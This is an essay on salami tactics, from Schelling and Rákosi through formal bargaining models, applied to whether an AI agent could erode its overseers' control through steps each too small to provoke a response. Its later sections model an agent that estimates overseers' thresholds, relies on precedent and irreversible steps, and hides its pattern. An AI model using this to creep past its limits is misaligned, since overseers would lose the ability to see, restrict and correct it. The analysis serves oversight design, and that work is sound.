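# Salami tactics against human red lines: could a capable AI advance by steps too small to provoke a response?

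## Red lines, response thresholds and small steps

Salami tactics gain ground on an opponent through repeated moves, each too small to provoke major retaliation. The best-known account comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who described a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water (Schelling, 1966, *Arms and Influence*, chapter "The Art of Commitment"). The child sits on the bank and puts his bare feet in, which does not yet count as being "in". If his parents let that pass, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. While they think about it, he starts wading, at first no deeper. While they decide whether wading is different, he goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because he walks back and forth. Soon they are calling to him not to swim out of sight, though they never changed their rule and could not say when he broke it.

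Schelling rested the story on three claims about commitments, meaning promises or threats to act if somebody else does a certain thing. The first is that most commitments are ambiguous in detail. Some governments make them ambiguous on purpose. President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, announced that an attack on Quemoy, a Nationalist island near the Chinese mainland, might or might not bring an American response, depending on whether it looked like the prelude to an assault on Formosa (Taiwan). More often, nobody can write the commitment down exactly. Even careful contracts leave some doubt, and even people who guard their rights jealously will overlook a minor breach because going to court costs too much.

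Schelling also claims that a commitment does not operate below some threshold, and that the threshold is usually unclear. No government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. An East German official who holds up traffic on the road to Berlin may really not have received his orders.

The third claim is that where no sharp line separates a minor transgression from a major one, an intruder can start with steps too small to provoke a reaction and gradually take bigger ones, without ever presenting the single large challenge that would trigger the promised response. Small violations of a truce, for example, can grow into larger ones in this way.

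Almost any rule has some ambiguity and a response threshold, which by themselves leave room only for petty offences. Those offences can add up to an advance if there is also a gradation, which depends on what the defender is protecting. Elsewhere in the chapter, Schelling remarked that a homeland "wants an absolute definition", because a country with several grades of homeland invites others to ask which grades it would fight for. A focal point is a limit that both sides expect each other to recognise because it stands out from its alternatives. "Not one toe in the water" would have been a better focal point for the parents than "not in the water". Schelling did not think salami tactics were reliable. In his reading, the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time, until the missiles of 1962 were more than the United States would tolerate.

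### The origin of the term

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Hungary, where people associated it with Mátyás Rákosi, the leader of the Communist Party after the Second World War. Rákosi used it to describe cutting away a rival party's members. *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi, 1952), a lecture to party members, describes how the Communists, with 17 per cent of the vote in November 1945, displaced the Smallholders' Party, which had 56 per cent. The Communists demanded that the Smallholders expel their "reactionary" members. In March 1946, after more than 40,000 workers demonstrated in Budapest, the Smallholders gave up 21 deputies, and further expulsions followed until the party fell apart.

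He described the party's economic demands in similar terms. The Communists "measured possible reactions carefully" and started with modest claims wherever they could, so that their opponents would not unite. They asked first for government control over the banks and only later for nationalisation of the largest ones. They nationalised industry in four or five phases over several years. They discussed their final aim, a dictatorship of the proletariat, only at party meetings, since talking about it in public would have alarmed their coalition partners.

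The State Security Authority was an exception to this gradual approach. The party claimed all of it from the start and refused to share any posts in it. Rákosi also called the victory of the Soviet Union, whose troops were in the country, the decisive prerequisite for everything else. So the party combined its small steps with a large one, taking over the institution that held the power to punish.

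The lecture is a victor's account and may make the campaign look tidier than it was. *Salami Tactics*, Popik's collection of early uses of the phrase, quotes a June 1947 report in *Time* magazine that people in Budapest were already saying Rákosi had "eaten the last of the salami", so the phrase was in use well before the lecture. It is harder to establish whether a plan existed. In *Dark Continent*, the historian Mark Mazower (1998), writing about Eastern Europe as a whole, argued that commentators had imposed the idea of salami tactics on the region in hindsight, and that the events themselves were muddled and opportunistic. Rákosi's text is good evidence of how a practitioner understood the method, but weaker evidence that anyone had mapped out the steps in 1945.

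Writers used the term "salami tactics" loosely for decades. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defined it for the study of international politics as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence in a competitive arena, at an adversary's expense, without provoking major retaliation.

- Rivalry. The same parties compete over a long period, and each regards the other's gain as its own loss.
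- Faits accomplis. A fait accompli is a deliberate change made without the other side's consent, which that side must then accept or try to reverse. A longer patrol route, a new fortification and an occupied province can all be examples.
- Limited scope. Each change is small enough that undoing it would cost the other side more than putting up with it.
- Possible repetition. The gains matter because more may follow. The party making the moves need not have planned the whole series, and a first attempt that fails still counts, since Maass treats salami tactics as a policy and not as an outcome.

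Maass built a formal model on these features to show when a rival will accept its loss. His definition is narrower than Schelling's picture. It excludes Schelling's example of a child who gets into the water against his parents' wishes, because the child and his parents are not rivals in a zero-sum contest.

### Deterrence, red lines and response thresholds

Deterrence means preventing an act by a credible threat of consequences. Schelling contrasted it with compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. A driver who parks across a road deters others from driving through, because they must decide whether to collide with him. Someone who wants the parked car to move has a harder task, because he must take action himself and keep it up until the driver gives way. A completed step moves the defender from deterrence to compellence. He can no longer just wait behind his threat and must act if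 he wants the old situation back.

A red line is a declared limit whose crossing should bring a response. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, recalls two well-known cases. President Obama threatened retaliation if the Syrian government used chemical weapons, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a chart at the United Nations to mark a limit on Iran's uranium enrichment. A defender can usually draw the line in several places. In their work on nuclear nonproliferation, Altman and Miller list uranium enrichment, the construction of a weapon and a nuclear test as candidates, and ask how much room each would leave a state to advance its programme while limiting the punishment. The Stanford thesis *Assessing Red Lines in the US-China-Taiwan Trilateral Relationship* reports limited consensus on what a red line is, and even less on where the lines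 between the United States and China lie.

Part of the confusion arises because people use one term for two things. The response threshold is the point at which a defender in fact responds, and it may differ from the declared red line in either direction. The parents at the waterside tolerated acts that their rule arguably forbade. Another defender might react sharply to something it had never mentioned. Gould-Davies, writing about Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, went so far as to deny that Russia has red lines at all: in his view it has, at each moment, only a range of options and a perception of their risks and benefits. That describes a defender who decides afresh every time. It fits less well where a defender has tied its own hands, and much of Schelling's chapter is about ways of doing that, such as burning the bridge behind one's own troops. (A capability threshold, in the safety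 policies of AI developers, is something else again: a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop.)

A probe is a small, deniable move made to learn how the defender will react. Schelling's examples are stopping a convoy and flying over a border. If the defender objects, the intruder says the incident was an accident or that nobody authorised it. If the defender does nothing, the intruder continues or enlarges the operation and has set a precedent. A probe can thus become a step without any further action if the defender acquiesces, meaning that they let it stand, even if only while taking time to think.

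Much of the recent writing on small steps uses the term "gray zone" for hostile or revisionist activity between states that stays below the level that would bring war. The US National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024) places the gray zone between peaceful diplomacy and commerce, at one end, and armed conflict at the other. It describes a gray zone campaign as a deliberate effort to stay below the perceived threshold for armed conflict. The lexicon, which Congress ordered, describes earlier definitions as generally vague. Some used undefined terms such as "ordinary statecraft" to set the lower limit, and researchers had applied the label to activities as different as nuclear weapons development and intellectual property theft.

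Others would abandon the term "gray zone". Stoker and Whiteside (2020), in *Blurred Lines*, objected that it confuses war with peace and presents an old practice as new, since Nazi Germany had already used subversion against Austria and Czechoslovakia before the Second World War. Milevski (2024), in *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?*, thought the complaint about novelty weak, because the better gray zone theorists never claimed that the practice was new. His own, more damaging objection is that the concept suggests a space with its own rules, in which the defender must also avoid escalation, but does not explain how a defender who keeps to those rules could win. Maass likewise judged such broad categories poorly suited to giving precise policy guidance. The term is adequate as a name for a region of state conduct, but it does not identify which act ought to bring a response. The narrower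 vocabulary of steps, red lines and response thresholds is more useful for that purpose.

### Overseers and what they defend

The same terms can be used to ask whether an AI that understands its overseers could gain an advantage over them through steps that each fall below their response threshold. The AI here is an agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions with software tools as well as answering questions. Its overseers are the people and organizations able to restrict, retrain or shut it down.

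A developer can withdraw an agent's permissions, change its behaviour through further training, or take it out of service. Outside evaluators test the agent and report what they find, so they influence it largely through the developer and governments. Governments can make rules, order a company to act and take it to court. Legal action targets the company or the person using the agent, and affects the agent only through what they then do to it.

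The overseers would be defending their control over an agent, meaning their ability to see what it does, to limit what it can reach, and to correct or stop it. This control consists of permissions, records and habits of review rather than a territory with a border, and Schelling's three claims apply to much of it. An engineer who asks an agent to repair a faulty program seldom lists every file it may change. A company is unlikely to withdraw a product because an agent once opened a folder outside its task. And access can grow by degrees, from reading a document to editing it to managing the system that holds it. Some limits are sharper, such as whether an agent has any connection to the outside internet, and limits of that kind could serve as focal points.

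Here, modeling overseers well means predicting their responses accurately. An agent can learn the red line from the written policy alone. With a good model of its overseers, it could also estimate the response threshold: which acts they will notice, which of those they will consider a fault, and which faults they will act on. The estimate might differ between overseers, or between a quiet week and a busy one. None of this requires the agent to have feelings or a hostile purpose. A good assistant must predict what its user would object to, if only to avoid it, so having this skill is not evidence of how an agent will use it.

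Maass's definition fits AI agents imperfectly. An agent can present its overseers with a fait accompli that is small and repeatable, but it is doubtful that the two are rivals, as the definition requires. Developers shape an agent's aims in training, though imperfectly, so the agent may not oppose them. If it does, they can retrain it, which no government can do to a rival state.

### Campaign and drift

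Humans could also lose ground to AI through drift, without any agent seeking that outcome. In a deliberate campaign, by contrast, an agent chooses its steps at least partly because it predicts that its overseers will let them pass, and because each step makes further gains possible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and the state. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, it can weaken both the explicit means of control, such as voting and consumer choice, and the implicit ones. The argument doesn't require AI systems to coordinate in pursuit of power, only that machines become the more competitive choice in one role after another and that people keep choosing them.

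Opportunism lies between the two. Maass counts it as salami tactics, and Mazower saw it in post-war Eastern Europe. An agent might take extra access whenever a task seemed to call for it, with no plan beyond the task, and still end up with far more than anyone meant to grant.

The distinction matters for deterrence because a threat of restriction or shutdown can influence an agent that weighs consequences, but there is nobody to threaten when the cause is a thousand separate purchasing decisions. It also affects what counts as evidence. A record of actions may show the same sequence of small gains whether or not an agent planned it. Telling the two cases apart takes evidence of why the agent chose those steps, such as its written reasoning or whether its behaviour changes when it has grounds to expect a different response.

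## Why a defender lets each small step pass

A defender may be right to let a small step pass, since responding costs money, uses up goodwill and can start a larger conflict. The same reasoning will apply to the next step. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) imagines the Soviet Union taking Berlin by such steps during the Cold War. The Soviets start by sending military advisers to East Germany and later cut off the western half of the city, and at each stage the Americans can find a respectable reason to say that this is not an invasion.

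The story leaves open when the Americans should have responded. The right time depends on what they would lose by responding, how likely a response is to work, and what they think is still to come.

### The two decisions

Maass put these quantities into a formal model in *Salami Tactics*. An aggressor decides whether to take a step. If it does, the defender decides whether to acquiesce or respond. The response can be war or something milder, such as economic sanctions.

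Call the value of the defender's position before the step Q. The step costs the defender i, and if it lets the step stand it expects to lose a further x later on. Acquiescence therefore leaves it with

Q − i − x.

A response costs r and reverses the step with probability v. If the response fails, which happens with probability 1 − v, the defender loses i and x anyway. On average, responding leaves it with

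Q − r − (1 − v)(i + x).

The defender should acquiesce when the first amount is larger than the second. Cancelling what the two have in common leaves a short condition:

r > v(i + x).

In words, the defender lets the step stand when a response costs more than it can expect to save.

The aggressor has its own sum to do. The step costs it c to carry out and gains it i, and it hopes for further gains, which we can call y. It expects the defender to acquiesce with probability p. If the defender responds instead, the aggressor suffers a punishment u and keeps its gains only if the response fails. The step is worth taking when

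p(i + y − c) + (1 − p)[(1 − v)(i + y) − c − u] > 0,

which rearranges to

[1 − v(1 − p)](i + y) > c + (1 − p)u.

The left side is everything the aggressor hopes to gain, multiplied by its chance of keeping it. The right side is the cost of the step plus the punishment it expects. An aggressor that is sure the defender will acquiesce needs only i + y > c.

Maass used these conditions to derive five circumstances that favour salami tactics. First, the burden of responding (r) is high, which gives an aggressor reason to fortify what it takes and to talk about the dangers of escalation. Second, the chance of reversal (v) is low. Once nobody can restore the old situation, a response can only punish, and the defender may think that pointless. Third, the step itself (c) demands little of the aggressor, as tends to be the case where local people will do much of the work or where the defender has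 only a minor interest. Fourth, the defender has little fear of further losses (x), so an aggressor will describe its aims as limited, appeal to principles the defender shares, and blame third parties if it can. Fifth, the aggressor expects to gain a lot more later (y).

The last two circumstances are hard to combine. A step is most attractive to the aggressor when it opens the way to many others, but the defender has to believe that little will follow. Maass noted that frequent or brazen steps make this belief hard to sustain, because the defender begins to suspect that no concession will satisfy the aggressor.

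An aggressor may also go ahead when it is certain of a response. With p set to zero, its condition becomes (1 − v)(i + y) > c + u. If the gains are large and the defender probably cannot reverse them, they can outweigh the punishment. Maass used this second case to explain why Russia moved into Ukraine in 2014 although it could expect sanctions.

### A campaign of twenty steps

An invented example shows how these conditions work. Suppose a campaign has twenty steps, and the defender loses 1 unit from each step it accepts and 10 units from responding. A response has a 0.9 chance of success, and a successful response ends the campaign. The defender cannot recover what it lost in earlier steps.

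Against a single isolated step, the defender would be spending 10 to save 0.9. Against a campaign that it knows about from the start, it would be spending 10 to save 0.9 × 20 = 18. Most defenders are somewhere in between. If the defender believes there is a probability q that it faces the whole campaign, and that otherwise nothing more will happen, it should respond to the first step only if

0.9(1 + 19q) > 10,

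which means that q must be above about 53 per cent. Few people would be that suspicious after one minor incident.

A defender naturally waits for more evidence, but each step it accepts leaves less to save, so the suspicion required to justify a response rises as the campaign goes on. The table shows how this threshold changes if the defender's loss from responding stays at 10, and if that loss grows by 0.5 with each accepted step. The loss could grow because the aggressor gets stronger or because the defender comes to depend on the new arrangement.

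| Step | Steps still at stake | Suspicion needed, cost fixed at 10 | Suspicion needed, cost rising by 0.5 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 53% | 53% |
| 3 | 18 | 59% | 66% |
| 6 | 15 | 72% | 92% |
| 7 | 14 | 78% | never worth responding |
| 9 | 12 | 92% | never worth responding |
| 10 | 11 | never worth responding | never worth responding |

If responding always causes the same loss, even a defender who is certain about the campaign gains by responding only up to the ninth step. At the tenth, eleven steps are left, and a response would prevent a loss of 9.9 on average but cause a loss of 10. The defender then has good reason to let each of the remaining eleven steps pass, and ends up losing 20. Responding to the first step would have led to an average loss of 12 (10 from the response, plus a one-in-ten chance of losing the 20 anyway). If the loss from responding rises instead, the defender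 gains by responding only up to the sixth step.

The defender's suspicion also grows, and the defender responds only if suspicion catches up with the level required for a response. Suppose suspicion starts at 10 per cent and each new step doubles the odds that this is a campaign. Suspicion then reaches 18 per cent at the first step, 31 at the second, 47 at the third and 64 at the fourth, just above the 63 per cent required at that point. The defender responds with most of its position intact. But if each step has a good cover story and raises the odds by only a fifth, suspicion is still only 36 per cent at the ninth step, and the defender never responds.

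So small steps alone do not protect this aggressor, because a defender who could see the whole campaign would respond on the first day. The aggressor also has to hide the pattern, make the defender give up more to respond, or make its steps hard to undo. The last of these is especially effective. If the chance of reversal were 0.5 instead of 0.9, a defender who knew everything would give up 10 to save 10, and would gain nothing by responding even at the start.

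A defender also has more reason to respond early if the last step is large. Suppose the defender loses 100 instead of 1 at the twentieth step, because the first nineteen made serious harm possible. The further losses from a campaign then total 118, and about 9 per cent suspicion is enough to justify responding to the first step. The defender could instead wait and respond to the twentieth step, if it would recognise that step in time and could still reverse it. An aggressor can remove that option by using the early steps to weaken the defender's ability to respond.

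The same figures show how much risk an aggressor should accept. If it loses 0.5 by taking a step and another 5 as punishment if it is stopped, an isolated step worth 1 makes sense only if the chance of a response is below about 8 per cent. If the aggressor expects nineteen more gains to follow, it should go ahead even when that chance is as high as about 85 per cent. With a lower chance of reversal, say 0.6, it should go ahead even if a response is certain. An aggressor with large plans may therefore take a first step that looks reckless to a defender who sees only the small immediate gain.

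Maass also merged the two sides' conditions into a single inequality, r > v(c + x − y), which makes the five circumstances easy to identify. But it can hold even when the defender would respond. If both sides expect nineteen more steps, x and y cancel out, and the inequality holds for any step that costs the aggressor less than about 11. Yet the defender in the example would respond immediately, since 18 is more than 10. The merged inequality follows from the two separate conditions but doesn't guarantee that each is met, so predicting acquiescence requires checking the defender's own condition.

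### Responding now, later or never

Maass's defender chooses between responding and acquiescing for good. Real defenders can usually postpone the decision, which makes early responses even less likely. Suppose a defender is 60 per cent sure at the first step that it faces a campaign, and a second step would prove it. Its expected loss is about 11.2 if it responds at once, 12.4 if it never responds, and about 8.1 if it waits and responds only if the second step comes. Responding at once would be the better choice only if the defender were more than 91 per cent sure. By this standard, the parents in Schelling's story, who were still thinking while their child waded in, behaved sensibly.

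Waiting does the defender little harm here only because the second step is so informative. If the aggressor can explain away that step too, the defender is worse off for having waited and has learned little.

Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, treated Britain's position in the 1930s as a problem of this sort. A declining state faces a rising one and does not know how much its rival wants. If the rising state's aims are limited, the declining state prefers to satisfy them, because war would be worse. If they are unlimited, it prefers to fight early, since it gets weaker every year. Powell's defender is uncertain only about which type of opponent it faces, but this makes both policies dangerous, because concessions may strengthen an opponent that will never stop, and resistance may start an unnecessary war with one that was about to stop.

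### A defender who foresees everything

An obvious objection is that a rational defender would foresee the whole series of steps. It would treat the first step as the start of a large loss and refuse to accept it, which would deter the campaign. Salami tactics would then work only on defenders who were confused or badly informed.

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, tests this objection with a model in which nothing is hidden from either side, so both can work out the entire future. Two states divide a territory. In each period the first state announces a new division, and the second, the defender, either accepts it or goes to war. War harms both sides, and the winner takes all the territory for good. The odds of winning depend on how much territory each side held in the previous period, so giving up land now makes the defender weaker in the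 next period.

The defender still gives way a little at a time because of the choice it faces in each period. It can fight now, or it can accept a slightly worse division and keep the option of fighting next period at slightly worse odds. If the new demand is small enough, accepting is at least as good as fighting. The aggressor knows the largest demand the defender will accept and asks for exactly that much. Both sides face the same problem again in the next period.

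In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. The aggressor then gains the same amount in every period:

c(1 − δ)².

Here c is the defender's cost of war, and δ (between 0 and 1) measures how much the defender cares about the next period compared with the present one. If c equals the value of holding the whole territory for one period, and δ is 0.9, the defender loses 1 per cent of the territory each period. Starting from an equal split, it is eliminated after fifty periods without a war. A more patient defender, with δ at 0.99, loses 0.01 per cent each period and lasts for five thousand periods.

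Foresight slows this defender's losses. If the territory had no effect on military strength, the aggressor with δ at 0.9 could demand 10 per cent at once, but would then get nothing more. Because the defender knows that concessions will weaken it, it refuses anything above 1 per cent. The defender therefore takes ten periods to lose what it would otherwise have lost in one, but the losses then continue. Fearon concluded that salami tactics generally work, since no state can credibly threaten war over a small enough piece.

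Whether the series of concessions ends in elimination depends on how each one changes the balance of power. If a little extra territory greatly improves a state's odds in war, the side that starts out larger gradually absorbs the smaller one. If it improves the odds only slightly, the concessions lead to a stable and roughly equal division. Who makes the offers matters little. When territory greatly improves the odds, a state that starts out weaker has to keep giving ground even if it proposes every division. So a defender needs to know both what a step is worth and what it will allow the aggressor to do next.

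The model's peaceful outcome also requires that the aggressor can make its demands as small as it likes. But some things cannot be divided, and if there is a smallest possible concession, a patient enough defender will refuse to make it. The aggressor will then either accept the status quo or go to war, depending on which it prefers. A concession that suddenly increases the aggressor's military advantage can have a similar effect. A defender might fight over a small piece of land, such as a river crossing or the Golan Heights, because the aggressor could not credibly promise not to use its new advantage.

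Slantchev's account of American troops in Europe fits this reasoning. The troops were too few to defeat the Red Army, but their presence meant the Soviet Union could not invade by small steps. It would have had to attack them, and an attack on that scale would have left no doubt about its intentions.

### When a defender fights early

*A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) models a weaker country that pays a stronger one to keep the peace, when neither can bind itself to future behaviour. A single large payment doesn't prevent an attack, because the recipient can take the money and then attack. A steady stream of payments works better because the recipient always has future payments to lose. If both countries care only about the average amount they receive, some stream of payments will always keep the peace, even when the payments make the recipient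 stronger. If they are averse to risk, there may be no stream that does so.

The result changes if the countries are risk-averse, so that each further loss hurts the payer more than the last. In one worked example, the payments needed to prevent war rise steadily and without limit. The weaker country foresees this and prefers to fight at the beginning, while the damage from a war is still bounded.

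This seems to contradict Fearon, whose result also covers risk-averse states. The difference is probably how bad the end of the series can get. Fearon's defender can lose all its territory by conceding, but it would also lose all of it in a lost war, so conceding never leaves it worse off than losing a war would. In Schwarz and Sonin's example, the payments eventually become far worse than an early war. The twenty-step campaign changed in the same way when its last step went from 1 to 100. A defender with foresight resists early when it expects the series to end in something it could not bear and when resisting now would prevent that.

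Schwarz and Sonin suggested that this fear explains why Louis XVI of France and Nicholas II of Russia would not compromise with their opponents before their revolutions. Each may have expected any concession to strengthen the opposition and lead to further demands. The examples are only suggestive, since both rulers had other reasons to refuse. They also show that refusing concessions can fail, since both rulers still lost their thrones and their lives.

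### The size of the available response

Fearon's defender can respond only by going to war, so r is very large compared with any single step. In the second half of their paper, Schwarz and Sonin examine what happens when a threat can be divided into smaller pieces.

In one model, a blackmailer makes a threat that would hurt both him and his victim if he carried it out. If he can only carry it out completely or not at all, he gets nothing, because the victim knows he would rather not do it. If he can instead take an action that brings only a small risk of disaster, and can repeat it, there is an outcome in which the victim hands over nearly everything that peace is worth to them. The blackmailer has a reason to run the small risk each time the victim fails to pay, because if he ever lets a missed payment go, the victim will stop paying for good. The model also has other outcomes, including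 one without any payments, so a divisible threat can succeed but is not guaranteed to.

One historical example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations for invading Britain. Publishing all of them would have made him a traitor in both countries, so the French court did not take his demands seriously. He then published a pamphlet containing a few small extracts. France let him stay in London and paid him an allowance.

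Here the aggressor has the divisible threat, but a defender can use one in the same way. Another of their examples is a manager who can only punish a worker by firing him. The worker then has to do just enough that firing him is not quite worthwhile, so he has all the bargaining power. A manager who can impose small penalties gets more work out of him, and may never have to use them. An overseer who could respond to an AI only by shutting it down would be in the same position as the manager who can only fire.

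The twenty-step example gives the same result. If the defender lost 0.5 by responding and the response worked nine times out of ten, it would do better to respond to any single step, because the expected gain of 0.9 exceeds the loss of 0.5. It would not have to decide whether it faced a campaign. Such a response is useful if it reliably undoes the current step, even if it doesn't stop the whole series.

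### Reputation

The example assumed that one successful response would end the campaign. If a response only undid the latest step, and the aggressor could try again the next day, the defender would give up 10 to save 0.9 every time. To justify responding, it would need some other reason to expect that one response would prevent later steps.

The usual argument for responding to a small step is reputation, because a response shows that the defender will respond to other things. This argument has a well-known difficulty, which game theorists call the chain-store paradox after Reinhard Selten's example of a chain of shops facing one would-be competitor after another. Suppose both sides know that there will be twenty steps, and know how much the defender loses by responding and by letting a step pass. At the twentieth step, there are no later steps to deter, so the defender will not accept a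 loss of 10 to save 0.9. A response to the nineteenth step therefore cannot deter the twentieth, and the defender has no reason to respond to the nineteenth either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

The argument fails if the aggressor is unsure what kind of defender it faces. If the aggressor suspects that the defender might be one that always responds, however much it loses by doing so, an ordinary defender has a reason to respond early to maintain that suspicion. Uncertainty can therefore protect a defender that might be stubborn, just as it can protect an aggressor that might have limited aims. But a defender that fights over every small step uses up resources it may need later, and will sometimes punish an accident.

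For a reputation to form, the aggressor must also be able to tell what the defender saw. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, studied a claimant who takes a share of a prize and a responder who sees only a noisy signal of how much was taken. If they meet once, the claimant takes so much that peace leaves the responder no better off than conflict would. Some conflict then occurs even though each side knows what the other wants, because a responder who always accepted would tempt the claimant to take more. More noise makes conflict more likely. In one example, doubling the variance of the noise lowers the chance of peace from 70 to 38 per cent.

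If the claimant and responder meet repeatedly, the outcome depends on who sees the indication. When both see it, the responder can set a trip-wire at a certain level. If the responder lets an indication above that level pass, both sides know, and deterrence collapses. That prospect gives the responder a reason to act, and patient players can hold the claimant to a moderate share. When only the responder sees the indication, deterrence fails for a wide class of strategies. A responder who is content with its share would rather overlook a bad indication than start a conflict, and nobody else would know. The claimant can work this out and takes the full amount. Wolitzky found the same contrast in versions meant to resemble salami tactics, where claims can only grow or where a conflict, once begun, never ends.

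## Finding the threshold, and whether to keep it secret

Wolitzky's responder could not see clearly how much the claimant had taken. An intruder, by contrast, usually knows what it has taken but not how much more the defender will tolerate. It can find out by trying, and Schelling's probe makes this low-risk because the intruder can disown it if the defender resists. The defender must decide whether to reveal the threshold and whether to respond the same way every time.

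### What a probe teaches

In a gentler version of Schelling's parked car example in *The Art of Commitment*, the person whose way is blocked rolls up slowly and dents a bumper instead of threatening a full collision. He keeps pushing if the owner gives way, and otherwise he has lost little and can blame the chauffeur.

If the intruder meets resistance, it learns that the threshold is close. If there is no response, it learns that the threshold is further off or that nobody noticed, which is just as useful to know. Schelling thought that an unchallenged trespass also raises the threshold, and he illustrated this with a fantasy in which the United States lets the Soviet Union have California and then fights when it reaches for Texas. The Soviets, he wrote, "could sue for breach of promise". The Americans might sincerely have meant to stop them at Texas, but nobody who had watched them give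 up California would have had reason to expect it.

A state that probes for a threshold can cross it by mistake. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, described North Korea's small attacks on the alliance between South Korea and the United States as repeated probes, calibrated to stay below the allies' red lines. He also noted that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, probably did not mean to provoke an Israeli invasion when he nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. Schelling suspected that the Korean War began as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold.

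### How far to go towards an unknown limit

An invented example shows the value of knowing the threshold. Encroachment is measured from 0, where the overseers have full control of an agent, to 100, where they have none. The agent chooses how far to go and gains one unit for each point. It keeps its gains if it stays at or below the threshold, but loses them and another 20 units if it crosses.

Suppose the agent believes that every threshold from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Its expected gain from advancing to x is then

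x(1 − x/100) − 20(x/100) = 0.8x − x²/100.

The agent's expected gain is largest at x = 40, where it is 16 and the chance of crossing the line is 40 per cent.

If the agent knows that the threshold lies between 55 and 65, it takes 55 at no risk and stops there, because one more point would bring a one-in-ten chance of losing 75. If the overseers announce a line and the agent believes them, it goes to that line, whether it is at 60 or at 30. If they forgive every crossing as an accident and only return the agent to the last position they accepted, it can find the exact threshold by advancing one point at a time until somebody objects.

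| What the agent knows | Where it stops | Chance of a costly crossing | Average ground the overseers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (any threshold equally likely) | 40 | 40% | 24 |
| The threshold is between 55 and 65 | 55 | None | 55 |
| An announced line at 60, which it believes | 60 | None | 60 |
| An announced line at 30, which it believes | 30 | None | 30 |
| The overseers forgive every crossing | The exact threshold | None | 50, if any threshold is equally likely |

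Small steps give the agent no advantage in the first row. An agent that creeps up to 40 learns that the threshold is above 40, but by then it has more to lose. The next point would gain it 1 and bring a one-in-sixty chance of losing 60, so it stops at 40, as would an agent that had jumped straight there.

The advantage of small steps comes from precedent. If each point the overseers accept raises their threshold by a fifth of a point, an agent that advances gradually does best to stop at 52.5, and this rises to 90 if each accepted point raises the threshold by half a point. A single jump gains nothing from precedent, because the overseers have had no earlier steps to get used to.

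The example also shows that forfeiture restrains the agent more than the penalty does. If the agent incurred the 20-unit penalty but kept everything it had gained up to the threshold, it would advance to 80. The overseers would have to raise the penalty to 60 to hold it at 40 by the penalty alone. So when an agent crosses the threshold, withdrawing all the access it has accumulated deters much more than withdrawing only the latest addition.

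### What a good model of the overseers is worth

An agent that can predict the threshold to within five points takes about 45 units on average, while an uninformed agent expects to take 16. The overseers lose about 45 instead of 24. They also see much less of what is happening, because the informed agent never crosses the line, whereas the uninformed one does in 40 per cent of cases. A record without incidents could therefore come from an agent that respects its limits or from one that can predict how much it can take without provoking a response.

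Such an agent would have little need to probe, because it could estimate the threshold from published policies, accounts of earlier incidents and its experience of what reviewers let pass. The defender would lose the early warning that probes usually provide. Forgiveness is also a bigger problem with AI agents than the table suggests. Many of their crossings really are mistakes, and overseers who punished every one would have to stop using the agents for much ordinary work.

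Some evidence suggests that language models can recognise an opponent's restraint and take advantage of it. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a tournament in which AI models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude, played opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Opponents escalated against GPT-5.2 because they trusted it not to respond aggressively. In one game it correctly worked out what its opponent was doing and held back anyway. Threats generally did little. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath was observable. In the few cases where deterrence succeeded, the side making the threat had already shown that it would follow through.

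The result shows that models since surpassed by newer ones could estimate an opponent's response threshold from its past conduct and act on the estimate. The models were playing rival states in a game, so the result doesn't show how they would treat their own overseers. It does suggest that such a model would weigh overseers' past actions more heavily than their announcements.

### Clear lines and vague ones

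The main argument for a clear line is that it makes backing out harder for the defender. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, pointed out that once a forbidden act has happened, carrying out the threat usually hurts both sides. If the limit is vague, both sides then benefit from deciding that nobody crossed it, and the intruder can foresee this. Schelling therefore recommended leaving as little as possible to judgement, even if the line then looked arbitrary. For example, a threat might apply to carrying weapons rather than using them, or to being near the scene of a crime.

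The penalty must be visible too. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. But it had not yet set the baseline amounts, so nobody could have checked whether it followed through, and the threat was not very plausible.

A secret line can't deter anyone who doesn't suspect it exists. In 1950, China sent troops into North Korea so quietly that they surprised the American-led forces. Secrecy gave the Chinese a great tactical advantage, but Schelling suggested in *The Art of Commitment* that an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded those forces to stop where they were, which might have avoided a war between the two sides.

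The argument against a clear line is that it permits everything short of it. In January 1950 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter that left out South Korea, and North Korea invaded in June. Schelling knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had influenced the decision to invade, so the example is weaker than its fame suggests. The concern is still reasonable, and Dulles argued in 1954 that the United States should not let an enemy know in advance just when, where and how it would respond.

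In the example above, the overseers have reason to announce their threshold if they are strict and to keep it secret if they are tolerant. If their true threshold is 60, they lose 60 by announcing it, whereas an agent that didn't know it would have stopped at 40. If their true threshold is 30, an agent that doesn't know it goes to 40 and they have to respond. They would do better to announce the threshold and lose 30, provided a confrontation would be worse for them than that loss.

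Staying silent partly reveals that an overseer is tolerant. If all overseers with thresholds below 40 announce them, an agent that hears nothing can infer that the threshold is at least 40 and take 40 without risk. But it still has no reason to go beyond 40, since the risk starts there, so the tolerant overseers lose no more ground than before.

Tolerant overseers might also announce a strict line. This works only if the agent believes them, and an agent that predicts their behaviour accurately will ignore the announcement. To benefit from a line at 30, they have to be ready to act at 30, and to keep acting there even when each crossing looks too small to be worth the trouble.

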